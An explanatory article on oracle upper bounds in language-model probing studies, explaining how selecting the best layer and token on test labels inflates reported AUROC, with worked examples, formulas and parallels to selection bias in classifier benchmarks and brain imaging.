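# Oracle upper bounds in probing studies: choosing the best layer and token on the test set

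## Probes, positions and how the oracle score is computed

In studies that probe language models, an oracle upper bound is the highest test score that any single probe reaches when researchers use the test labels to choose the layer and token it reads from. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained on a language model's internal states to predict some property of its text, such as whether an answer is false. The language model stays frozen during this training. A model has dozens of layers and a text has many tokens, so there are often hundreds of positions to read from, and the probe's score depends a good deal on the position. To build a working detector, researchers have to choose a position without the labels of the answers it will classify. They can then compare the detector's score with the oracle score to see how close their choice came to the best position.

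Some papers search over layers only, while others search over layers, tokens and probe settings together. A few report an oracle score without calling it one.

### Hidden states and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a hidden state, a list of a few thousand numbers. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) write h(l, t) for the hidden state at layer l and token t. A position is one pair of layer and token. If a model with 32 layers writes a 20-token answer, there are 640 positions in the answer alone, and more if the probe may also read the question.

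The usual probe is logistic regression:

P(false) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Training fits w and b to a set of labelled answers, normally with a penalty on large weights, called regularization. The researcher sets the strength of this penalty.

Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, describe one such probe, which detects answers that make claims unsupported by the documents supplied to the model. They average the hidden states of one middle layer over all tokens of the answer, put the values on a common scale, compress them to 512 components and fit a logistic regression. After training, these steps reduce to a single weighted sum, which takes under half a millisecond to compute. Averaging over the answer removes the need to choose a token. A study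 that compares the two approaches can list the average as one more option beside the individual tokens.

Rathmayr and colleagues used a linear probe because it can only recover what the hidden state already holds in a simple form, whereas a larger network might compute the answer itself. A larger network may not help much anyway. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), with a million training labels, replacing the linear probe with a small neural network lowered the AUROC (the score explained below) by about 0.001 on average over 13 models. The choice of layer mattered far more. On a true/false task, the best single layer sat at 64 to 80% of the model's depth for every size of Qwen2.5. With 100,000 labels, using that layer instead of the last one cut the probe's error by 0.018 to 0.085.

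### A small example, and the score

Suppose a language model answers 1,000 trivia questions. When asked for the capital of Connecticut, it may correctly write "Hartford" or incorrectly write "New Haven". A grader labels each answer true or false by comparing it with a reference. The probe then gives each answer a score, and a higher score means the answer is more likely false.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often just AUC) measures how well these scores separate false answers from true ones. It is the chance that a random false answer scores higher than a random true one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if two false answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three true answers score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the false answer scores higher in five of the six false-true pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes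 it useful for comparing probes whose scores are on different scales.

The researcher divides the 1,000 answers into three sets. They fit the probe's weights on the training set, say 600 answers, and use the validation set of 200 to make decisions about the probe, such as which layer to read. The test set, the last 200, represents answers the detector will be used on later. It can represent them properly only if the researcher didn't use its labels in the training or in the decisions.

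Suppose the researcher now tries three layers at each of two tokens, the last token of the question and the last token of the answer. These six positions are the grid, the set of all positions the study tries. The scores below are invented.

| Position | Validation AUROC | Test AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, end of question | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Layer 8, end of answer | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Layer 16, end of question | 0.76 | 0.74 |
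| Layer 16, end of answer | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Layer 24, end of question | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Layer 24, end of answer | 0.80 | 0.83 |

### The oracle procedure and its honest twin

The test-selected oracle takes four steps.

1. Write down the grid.
2. Train one probe for every entry in the grid, on the training set.
3. Compute the AUROC of every probe **on the test set** and pick the entry with the highest value.
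4. Report the test AUROC of the entry picked in step 3.

The procedure for the validation-selected probe differs only in step 3, which uses the validation set instead of the test set. In the table, selecting on the test set gives layer 24 at the end of the answer, with an oracle score of 0.83. Selecting on the validation set gives layer 16 at the same position, and the researcher reports that probe's test score, 0.80. The higher score of 0.82 in the validation column is not the main result, because it helped determine the choice of probe.

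In symbols, let G be the grid and A(p) the AUROC of the probe at entry p:

oracle = the maximum of A_test(p) over all p in G

validation-selected score = A_test(p\*), where p\* is the p in G with the highest A_val(p)

The oracle score can never be lower than the validation-selected score if both use the same probes and test set, because the oracle takes the maximum over a grid that includes whichever entry validation picks. It is therefore an upper bound, but only for these probes, with this training data, on these 200 answers. The bound does not apply to a detector that combines several positions, because the grid does not include such detectors.

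The true ceiling is the score that the best trained probe in the grid would get on unlimited data from the test distribution, and it is what most readers want to know. The oracle score tends to be higher because luck in a finite test set helps determine which entry wins. This excess is the selection optimism. The position chosen in practice usually scores somewhat below the true ceiling, and that shortfall is the selection regret. The gap of 0.03 in the example combines the two, and they can't be separated using only the two printed scores. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a study of models for brain recordings, choosing the layer on validation data instead of test data lowered the reported peak by 0.034 on average.

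Validation selection is common in current work. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, trains a probe at every sampled layer to predict how confident a model should be. It selects the layer with the lowest calibration error (the mismatch between confidence and actual accuracy) on validation data, then evaluates that layer once on the test set. It repeats this procedure for every model, dataset and random seed.

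When labels are scarce, researchers often use cross-validation instead of a separate validation set. They split the training data into, say, five parts, train on four and score on the fifth, repeat until each part has been scored once, and average the five scores. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares all 32 layers of a model this way and takes the earliest one with the highest AUROC. The comparison uses only training data, so it cannot bias the scores on the evaluation sets.

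### Variants of the oracle

Oracles differ in what information the researcher is allowed to use, and each addition to the search uses information that a deployed detector would not have.

The most limited kind of oracle fixes the token and searches only over layers. In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on the last generated token at each layer of several language models. They plotted AUROC against depth and starred the best layer for each dataset, which they call the oracle. It serves as a target for their practical rules for picking a layer. A deployed detector can also find the last token, but it doesn't have the test labels, which the oracle uses here only to choose among about 32 layers.

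A wider search varies the token position as well as the layer. Orgad and colleagues trained probes across the layers and tokens of Mistral-7b-instruct, from the end of the question to the end of the answer, and drew the AUC values as a heat map. In *Beyond Token Probes*, Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025) drew such maps of test scores for three models and boxed the best cell in each. Anyone who quotes the highest score from a map of test scores is reporting a test-selected oracle. Answers vary in length, so the grid needs token positions that are defined the same way for every answer, such as the first three and the last three tokens. With 32 layers, these six positions give 192 entries.

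A deployed detector cannot run this search, because comparing tokens takes labels. *Activation Oracles* (2025) raises the same difficulty for real audits: without ground-truth labels it may be hard to try out one token after another. (The "oracles" in that title are language models trained to explain the activations of other models, which has nothing to do with upper bounds.)

The grid can also include probe settings. With five regularization strengths, the 192 entries become 960. For Llama-3.3-70B, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) considered three types of linear probe, three ways of handling tokens (the last one, the average, or all of them) and the choice of layer. It tuned these for AUROC across domains on its own dataset and settled on logistic regression with averaged tokens at layer 33. Such tuning is ordinary, but it becomes part of an oracle when it is guided by the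 test labels.

Selection on the test set can also involve choices that readers are less likely to check than the layer, such as when to stop training a probe. *THEIA* (2026), a study of a neural network that learns three-valued logic, originally stopped training each nonlinear probe at the epoch (one pass through the training data) with the best test accuracy. The revised version splits the data 60/20/20 into training, validation and test sets, picks the epoch and regularization strength on the validation set, and uses the test set once. One figure fell from 70.4% to 69.9%.

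#### A separate best position for each dataset

Many studies evaluate on several datasets and report an average. The oracle may then use one position for all datasets or the best position for each, and the second option always scores at least as high. Suppose layer 12 scores 0.84 on trivia and 0.70 on arithmetic, while layer 20 scores 0.74 and 0.82. The best shared layer is layer 20, with an average of 0.78. Using the best layer for each dataset raises the average to 0.83.

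*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) finds that the best layer depends on the model, the dataset and the evaluation setup. For one of the two tokens tested, the median best layer was 15 layers before the end on TriviaQA (trivia questions), 9 before the end on GSM8K (school arithmetic) and 3 before the end on MedQA (medical exam questions).

An oracle that picks the layer and token separately for each dataset uses the test labels of every dataset and must also know which dataset each question came from. A live system receives mixed questions with nothing to identify their dataset. A hospital that runs its detector only on medical questions knows what kind of question to expect, so it is fair to evaluate such a system with a separate layer for each dataset, provided the layer is chosen on validation data.

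#### The exact answer token

Orgad and colleagues introduced exact answer tokens, whose position varies from answer to answer and so cannot be given by a fixed index. They define these as the tokens whose change would alter the correctness of the answer, regardless of the text that follows. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", the exact answer tokens are those in "Hartford".

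Probing at the last exact answer token instead of the last generated token raised the AUC for Mistral-7b-instruct from 0.71 to 0.85 on TriviaQA and from 0.74 to 0.92 on a set of mathematics problems. The gain was smaller for Llama 3 8B Instruct on TriviaQA, from 0.81 to 0.83. The authors chose the layer on validation data, so these scores are not test-selected oracles, and the extra information comes from the token.

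The authors used simple rules to find the token when the possible answers formed a short list. For open questions, they first searched the response for the reference answer. If that failed, they gave a second language model up to five attempts to copy the short answer from the response, and checked that the copied text occurred there. They dropped every question that still had no valid answer, so that a failed extraction could not reveal that an answer was wrong.

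Wang and colleagues call searching for the reference answer a "chicken-and-egg problem", because a detector that had the reference wouldn't need a probe. They also object that a second model adds cost. The first objection is hard to answer, but the second is more about money and time than whether extraction is possible. In a trial by Orgad and colleagues on 1,000 trivia samples, four models extracted the short answer from their own output with success rates of 95 to 99%. Orgad and colleagues also say they were more interested in how much there is to gain from these tokens than in how to find them.

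The search for the reference answer mostly succeeds on correct responses, so wrong ones mostly go to the second model. If the two routes tend to select slightly different tokens, the probe could pick up some of that difference along with the truth of the answer. Sending every response through the second model would rule this out. The authors mention this option but did not use it, to save computation.

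#### The best position for every single example

Taken to its end, the idea is to choose a new position for each test answer. For a false answer the oracle takes the highest score that any probe in the grid gives it, and for a true answer the lowest:

s\*(x) = the maximum of s_p(x) over p in G if x is false; the minimum if x is true

Choosing the best token on the test set is appealing because the most useful position varies from one response to the next, as Bar-Shalom and colleagues stress. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) also argues that nobody knows in advance which token of a statement carries the signal. A statement that has only reached words like "the city of" is not yet true or false.

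This number, however, is close to useless as a ceiling, because the oracle uses each answer's label to choose which probe's score counts, and that label is what the detector is supposed to predict. If ten probes guess at random and independently, at least one is right with probability 1 − 1/2¹⁰, so an oracle that can pick a correct probe for each answer is right on 99.9% of answers, even when the hidden states carry no information. Real probes make overlapping mistakes, which weakens the effect, but it always raises the score, and it grows with the grid of layers and token positions.

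Some oracles in neighbouring fields work on one example at a time. *CLAA* (2026) studies how to speed up a language model by discarding unimportant prompt tokens. Its oracle uses the known answer to rank each prompt's tokens, then runs the model again on the top few percent. This use is more sensible because the model still has to produce the answer from the remaining tokens.

### Declared and undeclared oracles

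An oracle is declared if the paper states that test labels were used to pick the position. Wang and colleagues do so with their stars. *GateWatch* (2026), a study of low-compute monitors for language models, goes further by printing test-selected and validation-selected scores side by side. The test-selected scores, in a column headed "Oracle", come from an earlier version of the analysis, which chose one setting of each method by test accuracy. Mean accuracy was between zero and 1.4 percentage points lower under validation selection. One method beat the reference probe on 17 of 24 tasks under test selection and on 21 under validation selection.

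Rathmayr and colleagues explain each of their choices in a few paragraphs, and few papers in this area give so complete an account. They chose the layer by cross-validation on the training data. They used the test set to choose the number of components (512) and the weight, out of 21 candidates, for blending the probe with a second detector. They add that by then they had scored about 944 configurations on the same test split. For results that need a yes-or-no threshold, they kept the default of 0.5 because a threshold tuned on the test split would only give an upper bound.

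An undeclared oracle is harder to spot because the paper reports a score for "the best layer" but not which data was used to choose that layer. Two papers from 2026 show how this happens without any sign of bad faith.

Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, study false answers by medical language models. They fit a logistic probe to the neuron activations of every layer and "report the best layer", which they describe as the one with the highest score. The mean AUROC over five cross-validation folds ranges from 0.767 for PMC-LLaMA-7B to 0.863 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Cross-validation ensures that each probe is scored on answers it was not fitted to. But if the table reports the winning layer's fold average, the same answers were used to choose the layer and to score it, and the description of the method mentions no separate data for that choice. An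 appendix widens the search to two token positions and two measures of neuron activity, and its last row gives each model's highest value over all four combinations.

Choosing the best layer and token on the test set probably has little effect on the AUROC values here, because each model supplies about 21,000 answers and chance differences should be small. The choice of best layer is much less reliable. For PMC-LLaMA-7B, the four combinations put the best layer at 3, 10, 2 and 8, with scores between 0.766 and 0.769. The paper's comparison with rival detectors also uses these maxima, and it would be biased if only one side's results were chosen this way.

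Yocam, Vaidyan and Wang (2026), in *H-Node Attack and Defense in Large Language Models*, train a probe on each layer and select the best one by AUC on "a held-out evaluation set". They divide 600 questions into three equal parts: one to train the defender's probe, one to train the attacker's, and one for shared evaluation. The evaluation set is held out from training, but they list no separate test set, so they appear to have used the same 200 or so questions both to select the layers and to compute the AUC values of 0.754 to 0.905 reported for those layers.

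The questions are "held-out" in the sense that the probe wasn't trained on them, but they were used to choose the layer. That choice affects more than the scores, because the paper also concludes from the winning layers that the signal peaks at about half the model's depth in all four models it tested. The paper has at most a third as much data as the medical study's smallest subset, so chance could easily decide which of two neighbouring layers with close scores wins. Testing the chosen layers once, at the end, on a fourth part of the data would have shown how well they perform on new questions.

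## Why the highest test score overstates the best position

A probe's test score depends partly on how good the probe is and partly on which answers happened to land in the test set. A researcher who picks the highest of many scores tends to pick a probe that was both good and lucky. The luck doesn't carry over, so the score usually drops when the probe is tested on new answers. Auctions have the same problem, called the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates an item tends to win it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes it in decision analysis, where people who estimate the value of several options and take the one that looks best should expect, on average, to be disappointed.

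### True scores and the true ceiling

Training fixes a probe's weights. From then on the probe has a definite AUROC on unlimited answers from the test distribution, although nobody can observe it. Call this the true score, A(p), of the probe at entry p of the grid. The test set supplies an estimate:

A_test(p) = A(p) + e(p)

Here e(p) is the error from testing on a limited number of answers. It averages to zero over many random test sets because the test AUROC is the share of false-true pairs that the probe orders correctly, and the chance that it orders a random pair correctly is A(p). So the test score of a single probe is an unbiased estimate of A(p), as long as nobody used the test set to choose that probe.

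In this notation, the true ceiling and the test-selected oracle are:

true ceiling = the maximum of A(p) over all p in G

oracle = the maximum of A(p) + e(p) over all p in G

Both definitions refer to probes the researcher has already trained. Retraining them all on another 600 answers would shift the true scores a little, and a different position might then have the highest one. The true ceiling is therefore the score of the best probe in this batch. It does not measure how much information each layer contains about whether an answer is true, since a position can score highest simply because the training sample suited it.

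### Why the maximum is too high on average

Suppose two probes both have a true score of 0.80, and on any test set each independently scores 0.77 or 0.83 with equal probability. The higher score is 0.77 only when both probes score 0.77, which happens on a quarter of test sets. On the rest it is 0.83. The oracle therefore averages 0.815, even though each probe's own test score averages 0.80.

The general argument is just as short. Let b be the entry with the highest true score. On any test set, the highest score in the grid is at least as high as b's score, because b is in the grid. An inequality that holds on every test set also holds for the averages over test sets. Writing E for that average:

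E[maximum of A_test(p)] ≥ E[A_test(b)] = A(b) = true ceiling

The highest test score is, on average, at least as high as the best position's true score. This holds for any grid and any errors that average to zero, even if the errors are correlated, as they are when all the probes score the same answers. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (van Hasselt, 2013) proves this for any set of unbiased estimates and shows that the two are equal only when the truly best entry is certain to get the highest score. If several entries tie for best, all of them must get the highest score every time. The oracle is therefore too high on average whenever a worse position has some chance of beating the best one.

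The highest score on a single test set can still fall below the best position's true score, because unusually hard answers in the test set can lower every score in the grid. The oracle is therefore always an upper bound on the test scores of the probes in the grid, but not necessarily on their true scores.

### Selection optimism and selection regret

Let p\* again be the entry that the researcher picked on validation data. The distance from the oracle down to this probe's true score is the selection optimism plus the selection regret:

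oracle − A(p\*) = (oracle − true ceiling) + (true ceiling − A(p\*))

Regret can't be negative, because no probe in the grid has a true score above the ceiling. Optimism can be negative on one test set, but not on average across test sets.

Papers print the test score of the chosen probe because they don't have its true score, and that adds the probe's own luck on the test set:

printed gap = optimism + regret − e(p\*)

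In the six-position example, the oracle was 0.83 and the validation-selected probe scored 0.80. Suppose that testing on many thousands more answers showed that layer 24 at the end of the answer had a true score of 0.815, the highest in the grid, and that layer 16 at the same token had a true score of 0.81. The optimism would be 0.015 and the regret 0.005, so choosing the best position would gain only a sixth of the 0.03 gap. The remaining 0.01 would be chance error in layer 16's test score, which was 0.80 instead of 0.81.

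Because the researcher chose p\* without the test labels, the chance error in its test score averages to zero over many test sets, and the average printed gap equals average optimism plus average regret. The true ceiling lies between the average validation-selected score and the average oracle score. Van Hasselt proves the lower bound for cross-validation by showing that when one part of the data picks the winner and another part scores it, the winner's score is on average at or below the true maximum.

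A better rule for choosing a layer can recover only the regret, which is the gap between the true score of the best position and that of the position the current rule chooses. If the current rule scores 0.80 and the oracle scores 0.86, better selection should be expected to gain less than 0.06, because picking the highest test result inflates the oracle's score. Even a rule that always found the truly best position would score below the oracle on average.

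The oracle always scores at least as high as any other probe from its own grid, so its lead over one isn't evidence of a better position either. Suppose all 192 positions in a grid are equally good, and a rule picks one at random on each of ten datasets. Barring exact ties, the rule has a 1 in 192 chance of picking the position with the highest test score on each dataset, so the oracle scores strictly higher on all ten about 95% of the time. A standard sign test, which counts how often one method beats another, would give this result a p-value of about 0.001, but it assumes that either method could have scored higher. A lead is informative when the oracle is compared with a detector from outside the grid, which can beat it.

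### A worked example with 192 equal positions

Suppose a study probes six tokens at each of 32 layers, for 192 positions, and every probe has a true AUROC of exactly 0.80. Every choice of position then has zero regret, and any amount by which the oracle score exceeds 0.80 is entirely optimism.

The size of the excess depends on how much a test AUROC varies from one test set to the next. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give the standard error (the typical size of the error) for n₁ positive and n₀ negative examples:

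SE = √( [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁ · n₀) )

Here the positives are false answers. Q₁ is the chance that two random false answers both score higher than a random true one, and Q₂ is the chance that one random false answer scores higher than two random true ones. A common approximation sets Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A).

With A = 0.80, Q₁ = 0.667 and Q₂ = 0.711. For 100 false and 100 true answers, the sum in the square brackets is 0.16 + 2.64 + 7.04 = 9.84. Dividing by 10,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.031. The 200 answers form 10,000 pairs, but the pairs overlap, so one odd answer affects a hundred of them. If the pairs were independent, the standard error would be only 0.004.

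The next step is to find how far the luckiest of 192 probes will typically land above the average. If the errors are independent and roughly follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, the expected maximum of M of them, in standard errors, is

m(M) = ∫ x · M · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(M−1) dx

where φ is the height of the normal curve at x and Φ is the share of the curve below x. The formula takes the chance that one error lands at x while the other M − 1 stay below it, and averages over all values of x. For M = 192 the result is about 2.73. The expected oracle is therefore 0.80 + 2.73 × 0.0314, or about 0.886. A reader who took the number at face value would think that some position in the model was much better than the rest, when in fact they are all the same.

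In one simulation, van Hasselt took 1,000 internet ads that all had a true click rate of 50% and showed each to 100 visitors. A click rate measured on 100 visitors has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and the expected maximum of 1,000 independent normal errors is 3.24 standard errors, so the highest measured click rate should be about 16 points too high. The simulated excess was above 15 points, consistent with this estimate.

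#### Adding correlation

Real probes don't make independent errors, since they all read the same answers. If the test set contains many obscure questions, every layer will find them hard. The simplest way to model this is to give every pair of positions the same correlation r, and to write each error as a shared part plus a private part:

e(p) = SE · ( √r · z + √(1 − r) · u(p) )

Here z is one random number for the whole test set, u(p) is a separate one for each position, and all of them have mean zero and variance one. The shared part raises or lowers all 192 scores together, so it can't affect which one wins, and it averages to zero. Only the private parts compete. The expected excess is therefore

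excess = m(M) · SE · √(1 − r)

The excess is proportional to √(1 − r), so the correlation r has to be very high before the excess becomes negligible. At r = 0.5, 71% of it remains. At r = 0.9, 32% remains, which reduces the excess on 200 answers from 0.086 to 0.027.

The table gives the expected oracle score for several values of r. It includes a test set of 10,000 answers, half of them false, where the standard error is 0.0044 at a true AUROC of 0.80. It also includes probes that only guess, with a true AUROC of 0.50 and slightly larger standard errors of 0.041 for 200 answers and 0.0058 for 10,000.

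| Correlation r | True 0.80, 200 answers | True 0.80, 10,000 answers | True 0.50, 200 answers | True 0.50, 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.886 | 0.812 | 0.612 | 0.516 |
| 0.5 | 0.861 | 0.809 | 0.579 | 0.511 |
| 0.8 | 0.838 | 0.805 | 0.550 | 0.507 |
| 0.9 | 0.827 | 0.804 | 0.535 | 0.505 |
| 0.95 | 0.819 | 0.803 | 0.525 | 0.504 |

The columns for guessing probes matter most when a study claims that a signal exists at all. An AUROC of 0.61 on 200 answers is 2.7 standard errors above chance, which would be fairly strong evidence of a signal if it came from a single probe picked in advance. But the best of 192 independent guessers also scores 0.61 on average. Van Hasselt cites a similar case from Varma and Simon, who tuned a support vector machine classifier on an artificial problem where its actual error rate was 50%. The best setting appeared to have an error rate of 41.7%.

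Correlation between the positions' errors also makes the oracle more likely to fall below the true ceiling, because the shared part of the error raises or lowers all the scores together. With r = 0.9 and equally good positions, this happens on nearly one test set in five.

### What makes the excess larger or smaller

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so a test set has to be four times as large to halve the amount by which the highest score overstates the best position. The standard error also grows when the classes are unbalanced. If only 20 of the 200 answers are false, it rises from 0.031 to about 0.061 at a true AUROC of 0.80. Such imbalance is common, since a good language model gives few false answers.

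Training each probe with several random seeds and averaging the results doesn't solve the problem, because every run is tested on the same 200 answers. Averaging reduces the random variation from training, but not the variation from which answers happened to be in the test set.

A larger grid raises the excess, but slowly. With 200 answers, independent errors and a true AUROC of 0.80 at every position, the expected oracle AUROC is 0.840 for six positions, 0.865 for 32, 0.886 for 192 and 0.901 for 960. Most of the excess comes from the first few dozen positions, so a study that searches over layers alone has a smaller excess than one that also searches over tokens and settings, but much of it remains.

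Using one r for every pair of positions is a simplification. Neighbouring layers usually have similar hidden states, so their probes tend to make similar errors, while a probe at the end of the question may make quite different errors from one at the end of the answer. Suppose that each block of four neighbouring layers behaves as a single layer and that the blocks are otherwise independent. The grid then has 48 distinct positions instead of 192, and the excess falls from 0.086 to 0.070. It would fall much more if every position shared most of its error with every other. Similarity between neighbours therefore reduces the excess only modestly if the search also covers very different tokens.

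The highest test score overstates the best position most when many positions are about equally good, because each has a real chance of scoring highest by luck. The overstatement shrinks as one position becomes clearly better than the rest. Smith and Winkler (2007) recalculated their example of this effect in a correction to their original paper. The figures changed, but the average disappointment still fell as the true values of the options moved further apart.

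How far ahead the best position must be to win reliably depends on the test set. Suppose that one position has a true AUROC of 0.80 and the other 191 have 0.70. With 200 answers and independent errors, the highest score among the 191 weaker probes also averages about 0.80, so a wrong position comes out on top about half the time. The oracle score then averages about 0.814, which is only 0.014 above the best position's true AUROC, but the position that a paper would name as the best is often 0.10 worse than the real best. If r is 0.9, or the test set has 10,000 answers, the strong position wins almost every time and the excess nearly disappears.

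The accuracy of the oracle's score is separate from the accuracy of its position. On a plateau, where layers perform equally well, the score is too high and the winning layer is arbitrary, but picking the wrong layer doesn't hurt performance. This is roughly what happened in the medical study by Vankadaru and colleagues, where four variants of the search disagreed about the best layer of PMC-LLaMA-7B but gave almost the same AUROC. If the study's roughly 21,000 answers split evenly between true and false, one standard error would be about 0.003, as large as the whole spread of the four scores.

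van Hasselt found a similar dependence in a second simulation with ads, where the true click rates ran evenly from 2% to 5% and 300,000 visitors each saw one ad. With 30 ads, taking the highest observed rate was the most accurate of the methods he compared. With 3,000 ads it was the least accurate, since each ad had only 100 visitors and its nearest rivals had almost the same click rate. Taking the maximum isn't always a bad estimate, then. It does well with few options, plenty of data for each and real differences between them.

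Averaging over many datasets cancels much of the luck only if the study averages before it picks the best position. If it picks the best position separately for each of ten datasets, every score is too high, and averaging the scores does not reduce the excess, which is 0.086 in the example with independent errors and 200 answers per dataset. If it first averages each position's score over the ten datasets and then picks one position for all of them, the excess falls by a factor of √10, to 0.027. A separate oracle for each dataset therefore scores higher than a shared one even when the best position is the same for every dataset.

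### How large the bias was in classification benchmarks

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, measured what happens when researchers tune a classifier on data that they later use to test it. Their main classifier, kernel ridge regression, had only two settings, the strength of regularization and a width that controls how far each training example's influence reaches. They estimated its error rate on 13 benchmark datasets with two versions of ten-fold cross-validation. In the "external" version, they tuned the settings once on all the data and kept them fixed. In the "internal" version, they tuned the settings again in every fold, without using the data held out for testing.

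The external version gave a lower error rate on all 13 datasets, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points, and the difference was more than twice its standard error on 11 of them. The two largest differences were on the breast cancer and thyroid data, two of the three smallest datasets, with fewer than 300 examples each. The two smallest were on the two largest datasets, with 7,400 examples each. On the thyroid data the error rate was 3.74% instead of 4.28%, so the choice of protocol lowered it by about an eighth.

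These are error rates, which don't convert directly to AUROC. The procedure was also milder than a test-selected oracle. Cawley and Talbot tuned the settings with a leave-one-out criterion over the whole dataset, based on predicting each example from all the others, whereas an oracle directly maximizes the reported score. Even with only two settings to tune, the bias appeared consistently.

Another experiment in the same paper shows that a wider search can make the chosen model worse. Cawley and Talbot compared the classifier with a more flexible version that has a separate width for each input feature. The flexible version is equivalent to the simple one when all its widths are equal, so with perfect tuning it could never do worse. But its test error was significantly higher on most of the 13 datasets and significantly lower on only one. On a heart disease dataset with 13 features, the flexible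 version improved the tuning criterion from 42.6 to 37.0 (lower is better) but raised the test error from 16.7% to 22.8%.

In probing terms, the wider search increased the regret by more than it raised the true ceiling, if it raised the ceiling at all. The same could happen to a researcher who uses 100 validation answers to choose among 960 combinations of layer, token and regularization. Choosing among a few sensible positions might work better. The loss is probably smaller for probes, though, because their grid is a fixed list, while the flexible classifier had continuous settings that could be tuned much more finely to chance patterns in the data.

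The bias can also change which method seems best. Cawley and Talbot found no significant difference between three classifiers when they tuned each one separately on every split of the data. They then rescored one of the three, kernel ridge regression, with a popular shortcut, in which researchers tune the settings on the first five splits and use the median values to score every split, including those five. It then came out significantly better than the other two, which were still tuned separately on every split.

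The shortcut helped some classifiers more than others, so the comparison was unfair even when every classifier used it. On five of the 13 datasets, it helped kernel ridge regression significantly more than a Gaussian process classifier, which is tuned by a different criterion. In a further test, the shortcut tended to help most where the tuning was least reliable. A test-selected oracle may likewise help two probing methods by different amounts, even if they search the same grid. If one method's scores vary more from position to position by chance, its maximum will be further above its true ceiling.

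Some of the shortcut's advantage did not come from reusing test examples. Cawley and Talbot repeated the experiment on artificial data, with 64 training examples at a time and separate test sets, and the shortcut still gave lower error rates. The median of five tuning runs is usually a better setting than the result of a single run. Someone with only one small training set can't take such a median, so the shortcut understates the regret they would face.

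### Circular analysis in brain imaging

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they choose which parts of the brain to analyse. A functional MRI scan measures activity in roughly 100,000 small volumes, called voxels, and researchers often analyse only the voxels that respond to an experiment. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) uses the term "double dipping" for using the same data for selection and analysis when the selection can influence the result.

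They demonstrated the effect with a decoding experiment that closely resembles a probing study. People in a scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. Within a brain region that handles vision, the researchers used all the data to select voxels whose activity differed between any two conditions, and they split the data only afterward. A linear classifier trained on the odd-numbered runs then identified both the type of object and the task in the even-numbered runs with more than 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

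Kriegeskorte and colleagues then replaced the brain data with random numbers and got equivalent results. Training and testing the classifier on separate runs hadn't prevented this, because they had also used the test runs to help choose the voxels. When they chose the voxels using independent data, accuracy on the random numbers dropped to chance. On the real data, accuracy for the task also dropped to chance, so that original finding was false. Accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75% but remained significant, so that finding was true but exaggerated.

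The 90% figure isn't a suitable estimate of the bias in probing studies, because selecting a whole set of voxels from a brain region can inflate a score by chance far more than selecting one position out of 192. If 192 probes guess independently on 200 answers, the best one reaches an AUROC of about 0.61. A study that used the test labels to select individual neurons of a language model and then trained a probe on them would be closer to the voxel case.

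The practice was common. Of 134 functional MRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008, 57 (42%) contained at least one analysis of this kind, and another 20 gave too little information to tell. Kriegeskorte and colleagues do not think that all 57 were wrong in their main claims, since the distortion may have been small or may have affected only a side result. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes another form of the problem, in which researchers find no overall change in a group of neurons, divide the neurons by baseline activity, and then find that the subgroups changed in different ways.

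Selection can distort comparisons even when the selected signal is real. In a simulation, Kriegeskorte and colleagues placed an active region in an artificial brain that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to condition D. They located the region by looking for voxels that responded more to A than to D, with a strict correction for the number of voxels tested. The method found the region but tended to include voxels at its edges where noise had raised the response to A. They then used the same data to test whether the region responded more to A than to B. The difference was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 simulations, although the true responses were equal. With probes, the equivalent mistake is to pick the best layer on the test set and then use the same answers to test whether it beats the last layer.

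## Judging rules that pick a single layer or token

Researchers who propose a rule for choosing a layer often compare it with the oracle. They measure how far the test score of the rule's chosen layer falls below the best test score of any layer.

### Gap to best and hit rate

Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, use four measures. Let M(l) be the score of the probe at layer l, L the last layer, and c the layer that the rule picks:

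gain over the last layer = M(c) − M(L)

gap to best = the maximum of M(l) over all layers − M(c)

Hit@1 = 1 if c has the highest score, otherwise 0

Hit@3 = 1 if c is among the three highest-scoring layers, otherwise 0

The rule picks only one layer, and Hit@3 counts a hit if that layer is among the three that score highest. Suppose five layers score 0.70, 0.78, 0.80, 0.79 and 0.74, in order, and the rule picks the fourth. The gain over the last layer is 0.05, the gap to the best layer is 0.01, Hit@1 is 0 and Hit@3 is 1. Each measure is then averaged over many combinations of model, dataset and probe.

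The gap to the oracle measures how much a wrong choice lowers the score. The hit rate doesn't measure this, because a miss may lower it by 0.001 or by 0.10. Hit rates also depend on the number of layers. A random pick lands in the top three 25% of the time in a 12-layer model but 9% in a 32-layer one.

Chance variation in the test set affects both measures. The gap includes the oracle's selection optimism, and a rule that always picked the truly best layer would still miss whenever a slightly worse layer happened to score highest.

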